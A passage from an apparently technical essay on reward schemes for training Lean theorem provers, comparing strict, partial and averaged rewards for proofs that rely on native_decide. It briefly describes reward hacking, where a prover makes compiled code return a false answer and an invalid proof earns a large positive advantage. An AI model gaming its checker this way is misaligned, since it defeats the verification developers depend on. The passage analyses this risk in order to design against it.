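| Reward of 0.5 for native proofs | +0.38 | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.77 |
| Average of separate advantages | +0.20 | +1.71 | −0.83 | +0.39 |

These figures are calculations, not results from training runs, and what they suggest about behaviour is inference.

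Excluding disallowed tactics throughout training gives the clearest signal when a kernel-checked proof appears but no signal when none does, so it suits a prover that already finds such proofs fairly often. Better tactics would also reduce the loss of signal. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, argued in December 2025 that AI provers should have `native_decide` off by default, and hoped for new automation that would handle small computations with efficient kernel-checked proofs. If such automation raised the share of attempts that produce kernel-checked proofs from 2% to 10%, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one such proof 57% of the time instead of 15%.

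*Partial reward* works as a compromise when a group contains both native and kernel-checked successes. With four native successes and one kernel-checked one, native proofs get a positive advantage if their reward c is above 0.25 and a negative one if it is below. Either way, they do better than failures. But when every success is native, dividing by the standard deviation cancels c, so native proofs get an advantage of +0.77 whether the reward is 1, 0.5 or 0.1. Partial reward therefore reinforces native evaluation as strongly as the permissive rule does on problems where the prover knows no other method.

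The same cancellation makes partial reward risky. If a prover finds a way to make compiled code return a false answer, and this gives the only success in a group of eight, the invalid proof gets an advantage of +2.65 however small c is. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the Kimina team did, makes the advantage shrink with c. A developer could also penalise only the tactic that calls native evaluation, using tactic-level credit like Kim and Yun's. However, their method treats everything after the first error as wrong, and the steps after a native computation may be correct.

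Scoring proofs separately under each rule and averaging the two advantages keeps a signal when all the successes are native, but at half strength, because the strict advantage is then zero. The developer can set the weight, which the partial reward doesn't allow. A proof that exploits the compiler would still earn some reward, so the checker would need to control which code the submitted file can substitute.

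Separate scores are useful even if only the strict one affects training. Comparing them shows how many problems the prover can solve only with compiled code, and developers can track that number over a run. Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct it for Kimina from published proofs. A training server could record both scores for every attempt with little extra work, since the same list of axioms determines both.

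Native evaluation can be allowed in exploration only, so that the prover may run compiled code while it works but must submit a proof that meets the strict rule, as in Moalla and colleagues' h1. Nobody seems to have trained a prover this way to test the effect of native evaluation, but the training loop of Ji and colleagues could support it. Their model writes a proof, receives Lean's messages and can then revise. With 32 attempts per problem, one round of revision raised the miniF2F score of their Kimina-based model from 64.7% to 68.4% and that of their DeepSeek-based model from 75.4% to 76.6%. These gains came from repairing ordinary errors, but a server could also report a native axiom as an error to repair.

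The prover would then have a draft to build on, whereas the plain strict rule gives it only a zero. A draft with `native_decide` confirms that the overall plan works and isolates the step that needs a different proof. If the revision succeeds, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the draft, because Ji and colleagues leave only Lean's messages out of the objective. The prover should therefore learn to use `native_decide` first and replace it afterwards. If no revision in the group succeeds, every attempt still earns zero, and training again has no signal to learn from.

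This last design looks the most promising for a prover whose proofs will be strictly checked, with the permissive score recorded alongside it. The replacement could still be another brute-force computation. A developer who cares about that would also need to measure the kernel's work, since two proofs that use the same axioms can differ by half a million divisibility tests.
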